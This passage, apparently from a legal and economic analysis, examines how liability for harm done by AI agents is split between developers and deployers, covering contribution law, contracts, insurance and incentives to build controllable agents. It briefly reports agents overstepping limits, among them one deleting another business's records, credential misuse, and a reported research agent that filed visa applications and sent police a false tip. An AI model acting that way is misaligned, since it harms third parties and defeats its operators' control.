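The Act applies whatever the legal basis of each company's liability, so a firm liable for breach of contract could claim contribution from a developer liable in negligence. The judge awards whatever is "just and equitable" given each company's responsibility for the damage, from nothing up to a complete indemnity. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Assessing contribution in damages*, judges can consider factors other than how far each party caused the damage, but these should play a limited role. A deployer that was liable without having been careless would have a good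 argument for recovering everything from a careless developer.

A deployer can claim contribution from the developer only if the developer was also liable to the victim. A&O Shearman and Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) both describe contribution as a way for an NHS trust to recover from the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool. But if the developer owed the patient no duty of care, as may often be the case with a general-purpose model, the trust cannot use the Act and has to rely on whatever its contract provides.

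A firm that settles the supplier's claim in good faith can seek contribution from the developer without proving that it was itself liable, provided that it would have been if the supplier's allegations were true. But it must still prove that the developer was liable, as Travers Smith's *Percy v Merriman White and Mayall* explains. In that case, a firm of solicitors had settled with a client and then sought contribution from a barrister. An accountancy firm that settled early to save legal costs would still need evidence about how the developer had trained and tested the model.

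The developer may also be abroad. Singh, in *Supreme Court finds that the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 is not overriding*, describes a case about a baby's injury at a German hospital, in which the UK Supreme Court held in 2022 that the Act does not apply automatically to foreign contribution claims. Judges must first decide which country's law governs the claim, so an English deployer's claim against a Californian developer may depend on Californian law.

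### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado has legislated on how developers and deployers share fault, but only for discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home, a loan or medical care. If someone sues over such a decision under the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The statute creates no new joint and several liability.

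An employer might screen applicants with software that unlawfully rejects older ones. If the developer marketed the software for screening, the court could assign 70% of the fault to the developer for how it built the tool and 30% to the employer for ignoring the results. If the developer sold it only for scheduling interviews and the employer chose to use it to reject applicants, the developer would not be liable under this section.

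The legislators also made void any contract term that makes one company cover liability for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. A developer can still rely on such a term if it had supplied the required information about the tool's uses and limitations and the deployer used the tool for an unintended purpose. Both companies can still claim on their insurance. Colorado already had a similar ban for building contracts, partly on the grounds that construction is safer when businesses answer for their own actions (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*).

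The new law is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay it. The attorney general published draft rules in August and, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, must finish them before the law applies.

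The supplier could not use this law, because deleting invoices is not a decision about a person's access to anything. As a model for other AI claims, the law has the advantage that each company pays for its own failures, whatever the contract between them says. But a victim may go partly unpaid if one of the companies is insolvent. The proposed AI LEAD Act would deal with that risk by making the deployer liable when the developer cannot pay.

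### How mock jurors divide the blame

In the United States, a jury often decides the percentages. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when jurors want to blame the AI itself, which cannot be a defendant. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four short scenarios. In each, someone lost $100,000 and sued both an AI company, which had developed the system and offered it to the public, and the person who had used it. (The study calls the AI company the "deployer". Its role is closer to the developer's in the accountancy example, and the user's role is closer to the accountancy firm's.)

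One scenario is very similar to the deletion of the records. A restaurant owner shares a web server with an electronics shop owner, who manages the server and has ignored two emails recommending backups. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix a slow website. The system finds the server full and deletes old order data, most of which belongs to the shop. The other scenarios involve a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript.

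In the experiment's first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. In the third and final phase, participants learned a pair of legal rules, such as comparative fault and joint and several liability, and saw what each defendant would owe as they typed their percentages.

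In the first phase, 36% of participants assigned the AI system some fault in at least one scenario. One of them assigned it 65% of the fault in the server case because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Of all 389 answers that passed a comprehension check, 97 (25%) assigned the system some fault.

Where that blame went afterwards depends on the benchmark. Three participants each began by assigning 10% of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then gave the AI's entire share to the company. Another divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, which left the victim with 12%, the company with 47% and the user with 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

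If the company should absorb all of the AI's share of the blame, 73% of these answers moved blame to the user or the victim. Only 27% did if the neutral choice is to raise everyone's share in proportion. The 27% figure is better evidence of a tendency to spare the company, because a person who ignored the AI would raise everyone's share in proportion. The 73% figure matters if the law should treat the AI's mistakes as the company's own, as it does an employee's.

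A shift of this size could cost the supplier a lot of money. For a $1 million loss, a jury might first assign 60% of the fault to the developer, 25% to the firm and 15% to the AI. If the AI's share goes to the developer, a supplier in a state with several liability collects $850,000, with $750,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the nearly insolvent firm. If the AI's share goes to the firm, the supplier collects only $700,000, because the firm still can't pay more than $100,000.

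The study shows that some people redistribute blame this way, but it is weak evidence of how often real juries would. All the participants had university degrees. They read one paragraph for each scenario, heard no lawyers or witnesses, and never discussed the case with other jurors. The researchers wrote the scenarios so that the victim was partly to blame, unlike the supplier in most versions of the worked case. No comparison group divided fault twice with the AI still included, so some of the change in their answers may just be people changing their minds. English civil cases rarely have a jury.

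Participants' answers changed little in the final phase. Of the 258 answers they gave after learning a rule with a sharp threshold, ten crossed the threshold. The data are too weak to support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that legislators could make careless companies and users jointly liable for AI harms without much risk of jurors inventing fault to help victims. For the rule with a 51% threshold, the estimated effect on findings that favoured the victim ranged from a fall of 1.3 percentage points to a rise of 14.9. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, citing an assurance about data safety that was not in the scenario.

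Their proposal would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but they acknowledge that it would not help when blame shifts to the victim.

### What contracts do to the court's division

The contract between the companies may override the court's 30/70 division. Software contracts commonly include a liability cap, which limits what one party must pay the other, and a disclaimer that excludes certain kinds of loss. They may also include an indemnity. The 1978 Act leaves indemnities in force, along with any express term that regulates or excludes contribution.

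The big developers' standard terms protect them well. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, records in *OpenAI Business Terms* that in August 2026 OpenAI's terms excluded indirect and consequential losses and tied its liability to the customer's spending over 12 months. In *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, it interprets the terms that took effect in June 2025 as capping Anthropic's liability at the previous 12 months' fees and excluding lost profits and lost data.

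Suppose the accountancy firm bought its agent directly from a developer on similar terms, for $6,000 a year. The supplier collects $1,000,000 from the firm, which then claims the developer's 70% share. If the cap covers that claim, the firm recovers $6,000 instead of $700,000 and bears $994,000 of the loss. The developer might even argue that it owes nothing because of the exclusion for lost data. A judge would have to decide whether the wording covered contribution claims, and English judges can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a company's standard terms.

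The supplier never agreed to the cap, so it can still sue the developer for the full amount. The developer could then claim the firm's $300,000 share. If the firm had also promised to indemnify the developer against claims arising from its use of the agent, the firm would owe the developer all $1,000,000. Without such an indemnity, who finally bears the loss could therefore depend on which company the supplier sues.

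The developers also give indemnities, but those from OpenAI and Anthropic focus on intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service Terms* promise business customers protection against claims over the output they use or distribute. This helps a customer accused of publishing a copied paragraph, but not one whose agent has deleted somebody's records. The services agreement that OpenAI used in June 2025 also made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, which a developer could cite when blaming the deployer.

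Some terms are more one-sided. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, for merchants that supply it with product listings, limit OpenAI's total liability to $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify OpenAI. The terms show what a large developer can ask of a small business, although these merchants are not deployers.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a developer and a separate deployer are usually both corporations, and so are well placed to negotiate over risk. That may be true of a bank, but an accountancy firm with six employees accepts Anthropic's standard *Commercial Terms of Service* electronically. Clyde & Co advise healthcare providers to obtain strong indemnities when they buy AI tools, which is good advice for buyers with enough bargaining power to get them.

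A deployer's own customers may also demand that it cover their losses. Suppose the accountancy firm's largest client insists on a promise to cover up to $500,000 if the agent damages the client's books. The firm can recover only $6,000 from the developer, so it would bear up to $494,000 itself. Application builders in the "squeezed middle" have the same problem. The firm can at least refuse the client or charge more for the promise, but it has no contract in which to limit what it owes a stranger such as the supplier.

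### Insurance for AI agents

Insurance can solve the problem of the firm that has only $100,000. If a policy covers the firm's whole share, the supplier is paid in full under any of the rules, so it matters much less whether liability is joint. But the firm's existing policies may not cover what the agent did. Standard American general liability policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property, so they may not cover deleted records even without any special rule for AI.

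Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. For some of its professional and management policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to claims arising from any use of AI. A deployer could therefore lose its cover for AI claims at renewal without noticing.

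Other companies sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that fail to perform as expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. How well such policies protect a deployer depends on their terms. A policy that pays only when a model performs worse than it did in the insurer's tests would cover an agent whose rate of credential misuse rose from 3% in those tests to 10%, but might not cover one whose rate stayed at 3%.

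Insurers' main difficulty is that the same fault can affect many customers at once. On the invented figures used earlier, 100,000 careful firms paying $200 a year each would cover their $20 million of losses. But those firms may all use the same model. If a bad update caused deletions at 1% of them in one week, insurers would owe $1 billion, or 50 years of those payments. Car insurers rarely have this problem because different drivers' mistakes are mostly unrelated.

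An insurer that pays the supplier can normally take over the firm's claim against the developer. But it gets only the rights the firm had, so the $6,000 cap limits the insurer too.

### Britain's scheme for automated vehicles

Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim directly. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or explain what the software did. The insurer can then recover from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. If the victim was partly to blame, the insurer pays less.

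The insurer's claim against the manufacturer rests on what the manufacturer owed the victim, so a liability cap in the car owner's contract should not limit it, which is an advantage over an ordinary insurer's claim. Under the Act, if the accident happened because the owner made a forbidden software change or failed to install an update that they should have known was critical for safety, the insurer still has to pay an injured stranger, but the policy may allow it to recover the money from the owner.

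A similar scheme for AI agents would suit the supplier well. The accountancy firm's insurer would pay the $1,000,000, even if the firm and the developer had both been careful. If the firm had switched off a confirmation prompt that the developer told it to keep, the insurer could recover from the firm. If the developer had been careless, the insurer could pursue it more effectively than the supplier could, because the insurer could compare evidence from many similar claims.

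The 2018 Act's scheme would be harder to run for software. It works for cars because motor insurance is compulsory, number plates identify the vehicle, and the government decides which vehicles count as self-driving. Nobody keeps a register of bookkeeping agents, and one firm may run several hundred of them for an afternoon. The Act also covers only death, injury and damage to property, whereas much of the harm from office agents will be lost data or money. Legislators could begin with agents that have dangerous powers, such as access to other companies' systems, and require the businesses that use them to be insured.

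Insurers would still struggle to recover from the developer. The Act gives them no easier way to prove that a manufacturer was at fault, so an insurer that could not obtain the developer's test results would have to bear the loss and raise deployers' premiums to cover it.

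## How each allocation changes the developer's reason to build controllable agents

Before an accident happens and a court divides the loss, companies decide how careful to be, partly by working out what an accident would cost them. The supplier can therefore recover its full loss under a rule that gives the developer no reason to build agents that people can limit, watch and stop.

A small numerical example shows how this happens. Suppose that an accident costs the supplier $1,000,000 and has a 4% chance of happening each year if nobody takes precautions. The accountancy firm can spend $3,000 a year on care, such as narrowing the agent's permissions and checking deletions. The developer can spend $10,000 a year per customer on controls, such as training the model to leave stray credentials alone and building in a pause before irreversible actions. (These figures are invented, and the chances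 are much higher than in the earlier examples to keep the sums simple.)

| Precautions | Yearly chance of an accident | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Deployer's care only | 3% | $3,000 | $30,000 | $33,000 |
| Developer's controls only | 2% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Both | 0.5% | $13,000 | $5,000 | $18,000 |

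Taking both precautions costs the least overall. If nobody is liable, neither company has a financial reason to take either precaution, and the supplier bears an expected loss of $40,000 a year.

The example assumes that each precaution makes the other more useful. Care reduces the expected loss by $10,000 on its own, but by $15,000 once the controls are in place. This assumption is realistic for an approval prompt, which does nothing unless someone reads it. It is less realistic if the controls reliably stop the agent from using credentials that nobody gave it, because moving stray credentials out of its reach then adds little. If the chance with both precautions were 1.8% instead of 0.5%, the total would be $31,000, and the developer's controls alone would be the best choice.

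### A deployer that can afford to pay

Suppose the accountancy firm has to pay for every accident, however careful it was, and has enough money to do so. It will spend $3,000 on care because this cuts its expected payments by $10,000. Controls would cut those payments by another $25,000, so the firm would pay up to $25,000 more for an agent with controls. The developer can supply them for $10,000 and keep some of the difference, so it will build them even though nobody can sue it. The total cost is $18,000.

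This is the best economic argument for making deployers liable. A firm that cannot retrain a model can still pay a company that can.

But the firm will pay extra for good controls only if it can tell them from bad ones. If it can't, a rival that only claims to have controls will undercut a developer that spends $10,000 on real ones. The firm then takes care, but nobody builds the controls, and the total is $33,000. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

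Two economic models from 2026 give different results on developers' liability, largely because they make different assumptions about what buyers can see. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms know how safe the language model is, so a safer model earns a higher fee. If a regulator shifts part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, safety spending and profits stay the same, and the fee rises to cover the provider's share.

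In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), by contrast, the buyer cannot see how much the developer has spent on accuracy. The buyer is an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who uses an AI system that sometimes states falsehoods confidently. The developer spends money on accuracy only if it is liable for the harm these falsehoods cause. Most small deployers seem closer to this buyer's position, at least until independent tests of controllability are as easy to find and understand as crash ratings for cars.

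Even well-informed customers may not solve the problem, because the developer trains one model for all of them. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, so the controls cost $10 million a year. To cover that cost, it would need 400 customers that were liable, informed and able to pay if it could collect the full $25,000 from each, or 800 if it could bargain for only half. If it could get only half and had 700 such customers, it would not build the controls, although they would save far more than they cost. Tsoy finds a similar collective-action problem, in which firms may be willing as a group to pay for a safer model, but each bargains separately, so the provider may not receive enough to justify the spending.

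### A deployer with little to lose

Now suppose the firm has only $100,000. An accident can cost it no more than that, so doing nothing costs it an average of $4,000 a year (4% of $100,000). Care would cost it $6,000, made up of $3,000 for the care itself and $3,000 in expected payments. Care and controls together would cost it $13,500. The firm therefore buys neither, and the total cost is $40,000, of which the supplier bears $36,000.

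Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave this argument its standard form. His simplest example is a person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm and treats the liability as if it were $30,000. Such people take too little care and do too many risky things. In the worked example, an agent brings the poor firm a net benefit of $5,000 a year but causes an expected $40,000 of harm. The agent still looks worth using to the firm, because the firm expects to pay only $4,000.

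The firm also has little reason to insure itself. Full cover without precautions would cost at least $40,000 a year, and $36,000 of that would pay for losses the supplier would otherwise bear.

Legislators could require the firm to have a minimum amount of money or insurance. Shavell (2005) analyses minimum asset requirements for people who could not pay for the harm they cause. An informed firm in the example takes care once it has more than $300,000 at stake, and also buys the controls once it has more than $400,000 at stake. It therefore doesn't need the full $1,000,000 to have reason to do both, though the supplier would recover its whole loss only if the firm had that much.

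Compulsory insurance would pay the supplier, but it would improve the agent only if insurers could check the precautions. An insurer that could check them might charge $40,000 for an uncontrolled agent and $5,000 for one with both precautions. The firm would then spend $13,000 on precautions to save $35,000 in premiums. If every deployer paid the same premium regardless of its precautions, insurance would give deployers no reason to buy a better agent.

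A business can also arrange to have little to lose. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi injured a pedestrian in New York. The company that owned it had two taxis and the minimum $10,000 of insurance, and the victim alleged that the same man had set up ten such companies. The state's highest court held that setting up the companies this way did not alone make him personally liable. A large deployer could similarly run its riskiest agents through a small subsidiary.

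Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful defendant avoids negligence liability altogether. Without the developer's controls, the $100,000 firm would spend $3,000 on care under negligence to avoid $4,000 in expected payments, but under strict liability the same $3,000 would reduce its expected payments by only $1,000.

The same firm might stop taking care once the developer improves the model. With controls in place, carelessness costs the firm an average of $2,000 a year in negligence damages, less than the $3,000 that care costs. But care has become more valuable to the supplier, since it now prevents $15,000 of expected loss. De Chiara and colleagues find a similar effect that doesn't depend on poverty, in which a more accurate system can lead experts to stop checking its output even when checking is still worthwhile.

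### A developer that pays for the harm

If the developer is strictly liable instead, it builds the controls whether or not its customers can see them, because they cost $10,000 and save it $20,000. But the accountancy firm no longer pays for accidents, so it stops spending $3,000 on care. The total cost is $30,000, which is lower than under a rule that leaves a poor or uninformed deployer liable, but $12,000 higher than in the best outcome.

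Restoring the firm's care would cut the developer's expected payments by $15,000, so the developer could offer the firm a $4,000 discount and still come out ahead. A contract could require the firm to limit the agent to the files it needs. Design might work better, because the developer can make narrow permissions the default and stop the agent when nobody has reviewed a deletion. If the developer can secure the care for about $3,000, the total falls to $18,000, even when the firm has only $100,000. But it cannot secure every kind of care, because software cannot easily make people read what they approve.

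Contracts can also undermine a rule that makes the developer liable. Raising the licence fee to cover expected accidents leaves the developer with a reason to prevent them, since it still saves money on each accident it prevents. But an indemnity moves the cost of each accident back to the deployer. If a small deployer promised to cover every accident, the developer would pay only what the deployer could not. If a large but uninformed deployer made the same promise, the developer would have no reason to build the controls.

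Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, conclude that a manufacturer should not be liable for harm its customers do to strangers if the customers can pay for that harm themselves. If customers have limited assets and are otherwise alike, the best rule makes the customer pay first and the manufacturer cover the shortfall.

For the firm with $100,000, this allocation would leave the developer paying $900,000 after an accident. Controls would save the developer at least $18,000 a year, so it would build them. With the controls in place, a firm with $400,000 would take care, because care would save it $6,000 and cost $3,000. The total would be $18,000. If the developer had to pay everything, that firm would have no reason to take care.

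One weakness is that some customers use an agent more than others. A business that gives an agent a great deal of work may both value it more and cause more accidents. If the developer charges every customer the same to cover its share of the losses, occasional users subsidise heavy ones, and some occasional users stop buying. A more serious weakness for AI is that the case for leaving liability with customers who can pay assumes, as De Chiara and colleagues note, that everyone can observe how much the manufacturer spends on safety. A rich deployer that cannot judge an agent's controls would leave no shortfall for the developer to cover, and so would give the developer no reason to build those controls.

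In the paper's model, making the operator liable is better only when it is essential to get a person to check the system. As AI becomes accurate enough to need less checking, making the developer liable becomes the better choice. The paper also considers making the developer liable only if the user supervised the system properly. In the worked example, this would give a solvent firm a reason to take care and the developer a reason to build controls, for a total of $18,000. But a court would have to establish whether the supervision took place. The model concerns experts who receive advice and then decide what to do, so it may understate the case for developer liability when an agent acts in nine seconds and nobody has time to check.

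Economists have studied a similar choice between holding workers or employers liable. Alan Sykes argued in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) that the employer's liability matters little if the worker can pay damages and the two can bargain cheaply, because they will divide the cost between themselves. It matters more when the worker is poor, since the employer could otherwise avoid part of the cost of the harm its business causes. Vicarious liability works best if the employer can see how careful the worker is and reward or punish them accordingly.

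An AI agent has no money, so its deployer can't make it more careful by threatening to cut its pay. Kolt warns more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The deployer's liability therefore improves the agent's conduct only if it reaches the developer through the agent's price, a claim for contribution or the developer's own liability as a second employer.

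### Sharing strict liability

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the familiar principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. It adds that where several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that a rule exempts from liability will tend to spend too little on doing so. Both companies in the example can reduce the risk, so a court might make each strictly liable for part of the loss.

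Splitting the loss between the developer and the firm can give both a reason to take precautions. If the firm takes care, the developer must bear at least 40% of the loss to find the controls worthwhile, because they save $25,000 in total and cost the developer $10,000. If the controls exist, the firm must bear at least 20% to find care worthwhile, because care saves $15,000 and costs the firm $3,000. Any developer's share between 40% and 80% therefore produces both precautions, so a judge would not have to calculate the percentages exactly.

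The result depends on each precaution costing much less than the loss it prevents. If the controls cost $22,000, they would still be worth building, but the developer would build them only if it bore at least 88% of the loss. That would leave the firm with at most 12%, which is too little to make it take care, so no fixed division would produce both precautions. A negligence rule could, because each company that failed to take its own precaution could have to pay the entire loss.

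### The legal rules in the example

The table below applies the main rules to three deployers. It assumes that the deployer knows of the agent's dangerous tendency, that the agent's act would have been a wrong if a human employee had done it, and that the non-delegable duty covers the developer's work. Where both companies are liable, the developer pays whatever the deployer cannot. The table also assumes that no contract shifts the loss afterwards.

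| Rule | Deployer can pay and can judge controls | Deployer can pay but cannot judge controls | Deployer can judge controls but has only $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper's or employer's rule, deployer only | $18,000 | $33,000 | $40,000 |
| Employer's rule, both companies sharing equally | $18,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Non-delegable duty, deployer only | $18,000 | $33,000 | $40,000 |
| Negligence, if the supplier can prove either company's carelessness | $18,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
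| Negligence, if the supplier can prove only the deployer's carelessness | $33,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Strict liability, developer only | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Strict liability for the deployer, with the developer covering any shortfall | $18,000 | $33,000 | $30,000 |

Each $30,000 total in the table could fall to $18,000 if the developer could use a contract or the agent's design to ensure that the deployer takes care. The totals do not show who bears the remaining risk. When both companies are careful, the supplier bears the remaining $5,000 under negligence or the non-delegable duty, and one of the two companies bears it under the strict rules.

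Negligence looks very good in the table if courts can reliably identify carelessness, but the developer will build the controls only if it expects to lose in court often enough. If it leaves them out and the deployer is careful, the expected harm is $30,000. The developer would then save money by omitting the controls if fewer than one in three victims sued and proved its carelessness.

The supplier may also be unable to prove causation. If neither company takes precautions, the firm's care would have prevented one accident in four and the developer's controls exactly half, so the supplier could not show that either failure alone more likely than not caused its loss. Both companies might then escape liability, and neither would gain by becoming careful on its own. A sensible judge would consider the failures together, since the two precautions combined would have prevented seven accidents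 in eight.

Strict liability would also discourage firms from using agents whose full cost exceeds what they bring in, an advantage the table leaves out. An agent used with both precautions still costs $18,000 a year, but a careful firm that is liable only in negligence pays $13,000 of that. If the agent brings in $15,000, the firm will use it.

That argument assumes the companies receive most of the agent's benefits. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) lists benefits to other people among the features that may justify adjusting ordinary tort law for AI. An agent that helps a hospital detect an epidemic early could be worth using even if neither the hospital nor the developer earned enough to pay for its accidents. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes such benefits into account. The point is much weaker for bookkeeping agents, whose benefits go mostly to the firms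 that buy them.

### Control that a company can give up

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes making whichever company controls a layer of an AI system liable for failures in that layer. A deployer would not be liable for layers it cannot control merely because it is called the owner of the whole system. The proposal is attractive because the company that pays for a failure is the one that can do something about it.

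Tying liability to control gives a company a reason to reduce its control. Suppose a developer can keep a remote switch for stopping misbehaving agents, which costs $1,000 a year per customer and prevents $4,000 of expected loss. If keeping the switch also made the developer liable for another $5,000 of expected loss, the developer would prefer to remove it. Deployers have a similar reason to avoid close supervision, which could make them look more like employers.

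Courts can avoid much of this by asking what control a company could reasonably have kept, as well as what control it had on the day of the accident. A developer that removed the switch would then be careless for removing it. A product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) refers to the adequacy of control mechanisms, which is consistent with this approach. By the Institute's summary, its strict liability bill covers companies that "train or control" the most powerful models, so a developer that gave up control of a model after release would still be covered for having trained it.

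This reply has limits. A carmaker could put a remote brake in every car, but the brake would create its own dangers and customers might reasonably refuse it. The same may be true of a switch that lets a developer shut down a hospital's agents. The court would have to weigh the benefits of control against its drawbacks, as it would in an ordinary negligence case.

### Knowledge that a company can avoid

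The rule for tame animals can reward a deployer for staying ignorant, and negligence can do the same for a developer. Suppose that victims can prove the developer's carelessness in 20% of accidents if it has never tested for the misuse of credentials, but in 80% if it has a bad test result on file. If the deployer is careful and the developer builds no controls, the developer's expected payments are $6,000 in the first case and $24,000 in the second. If the developer tests and finds the problem, it will spend $10,000 on controls. If it doesn't test, it will leave the controls out and expect to pay $6,000. Not testing saves the developer $4,000 per customer but raises the total cost from $18,000 to $33,000.

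Ramakrishnan expects tort liability to discourage leading developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This especially worries him because society depends on those developers to discover the risks.

Finding out what an agent has done can depend on the company's willingness to look, and a company that expected every such discovery to bring lawsuits would have less reason to search. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an Anthropic research agent tried to complete US visa applications and sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither incident did much harm. Anthropic seems to have discovered them while searching old logs, and it told the governments concerned months after they happened. This case is no evidence that Anthropic delayed because it feared lawsuits.

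Strict liability gives a developer less reason to avoid testing. The developer pays whether or not it knew of the danger, so a test that helps it prevent accidents saves it money. But it may still want to hide incidents from victims who do not know that an agent harmed them. Under negligence, courts can achieve a similar result by holding a developer to what reasonable testing would have revealed. A developer would then gain nothing by failing to test for an obvious danger, but courts would struggle to decide what it should have discovered about a danger nobody had imagined.

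Companies can shape the evidence as well as avoid it. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) argues that the best liability rule for an AI system acting as a doctor depends on what the medical record can prove. Chan finds that making the AI side pay for its faults can work as accident law ideally should if the record separates the AI's avoidable errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and the natural course of the disease. But developers also design the record, and they might fill it with warnings that help in court and omit the details that would explain a mistake. The developer of a bookkeeping agent could do the same with its logs, so legislators might have to specify what agents must record.

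Another response is to reward openness. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a policy of giving companies immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Immunity would remove the reason to hide test results, but it would also remove liability as a reason to build controls, so the audit would have to provide that incentive instead. The developer would build the $10,000 controls if the auditor insisted on them, but if the auditor only checked that a safety policy existed, the developer could comply and leave the agent as dangerous as before.

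A narrower protection would cover what a developer discloses about an accident but leave the developer open to liability for the accident itself. In the United States, lawyers cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages, but victims of air crashes can still sue airlines and manufacturers. Legislators could similarly stop claimants from using a developer's report to a safety regulator while letting them prove the same facts in other ways. Claimants would lose some useful evidence, but other developers could learn about the danger before their own agents caused similar accidents.

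Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation, which would pay victims from a fund without deciding who was to blame. Such a fund would suit a supplier that cannot prove anything about the model. Its effect on developers would depend on who paid into it. A flat charge on every agent would give developers no reason to improve their agents, while a charge that fell when an agent caused fewer accidents would work more like strict liability.

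Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after harm occurs is not enough, and that government bodies or credibly neutral experts should have the power to check developers' work in advance. This seems right for dangers that developers would rather not discover. Advance checks are less necessary for familiar failures, such as the misuse of credentials, which courts can expect every developer to test for.

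### Open-weight models and developers' customers

Kahn reports that strict liability has been gaining support, but that it might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may earn nothing from users, so it has no fee to raise when it becomes liable. It also cannot require careful configuration, monitor the agent or correct a copy on someone else's computer. A commercial developer in the example could add its $30,000 of expected costs to the price, but a developer that gives its model away would have to bear them or stop releasing it.

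A general exemption for open-weight models could let developers avoid liability by releasing weights, and would give poorer deployers a strong reason to choose these cheaper models. In an extension of Tsoy's model, firms that use an open-weight model generally have less safety overall, because they do not benefit from the provider's spending on safety. A reasonable compromise would make an open-weight developer liable for careless training or release, and make any company that sells an agent built on the model strictly liable for that agent. Open-weight developers would then be exempt from strict liability because they lack income from the model and control over it after release.

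A developer could also release a model in stages. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker that both look for flaws in the bank's software. Giving the bank access to an AI model first lets it repair flaws before the attacker can search for them, and liability affects how hard the bank works during that time. Full liability can be best if the bank has long enough, but a shorter head start with partial liability may be better if delaying wider access is harmful. Greater liability is therefore most useful when a company has time to respond to it. If a developer released the weights to everyone at once, neither the bank nor the attacker's other victims would have that time.

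The worry about customers' businesses arises because a strictly liable developer's customers waste $12,000 by not taking care. If the developer cannot make accountancy firms configure its agent properly, it could stop selling them the agent and offer bookkeeping itself. It would then make both safety decisions and bring the total down to $18,000. That would be good for suppliers, but a few AI companies could end up competing with many of the businesses that now buy from them.

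A developer that moved into bookkeeping itself would need to understand the work, win clients and comply with the rules for accountants, which could cost more than the move saved. Contracts and restrictive defaults are a less drastic way to get the same care. Liability is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for such a move, though it could matter to a developer already considering one.

Strict liability may also discourage people from using agents. Tsoy finds that new liability makes each safety improvement more valuable to a provider but reduces its profits, and so reduces what it can gain by investing. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the new cost the provider can prevent. A developer that can halve its payments by improving controls will probably spend more on them. If most accidents would happen anyway, it may sell fewer agents and invest less in each. Tsoy's analysis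 excludes catastrophes, where even a large developer might be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. A company worth $50 billion can pay at most that amount, so it would treat a $1 trillion loss as if it were only 5% as large.

### Evidence from doctors, implants and fuel tanks

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that inventors patented fewer medical devices after American states limited the liability of doctors and other healthcare providers. The likely reason is that doctors who face lawsuits want equipment that helps them avoid mistakes, and manufacturers develop it. This supports the idea that liability for deployers can lead developers to build controls. But doctors and hospitals are expert buyers with insurance, so they resemble the solvent, informed deployer more than the six-person accountancy firm.

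Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), shows how suppliers' liability risk can reduce innovation in the products that use their materials. Vitek made jaw implants with a material from the chemical company DuPont. When many of the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patenting of implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical technologies, while the suppliers' own patenting of such materials did not change significantly. Congress gave suppliers of implant materials legal protection in 1998.

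DuPont's experience with implants is a warning about suing the richest company in a supply chain. A developer facing strict liability might refuse to let hospitals or small firms use its models, and useful products built on them could disappear. But a leading developer has more reason to stay in the market than DuPont, which earned very little from implants, because AI agents are central to the developer's business. It can also do more to make the product safer, because it decides how the agents behave, while DuPont did not design the implants. The comparison is closer for a small medical application that brings the developer almost no income.

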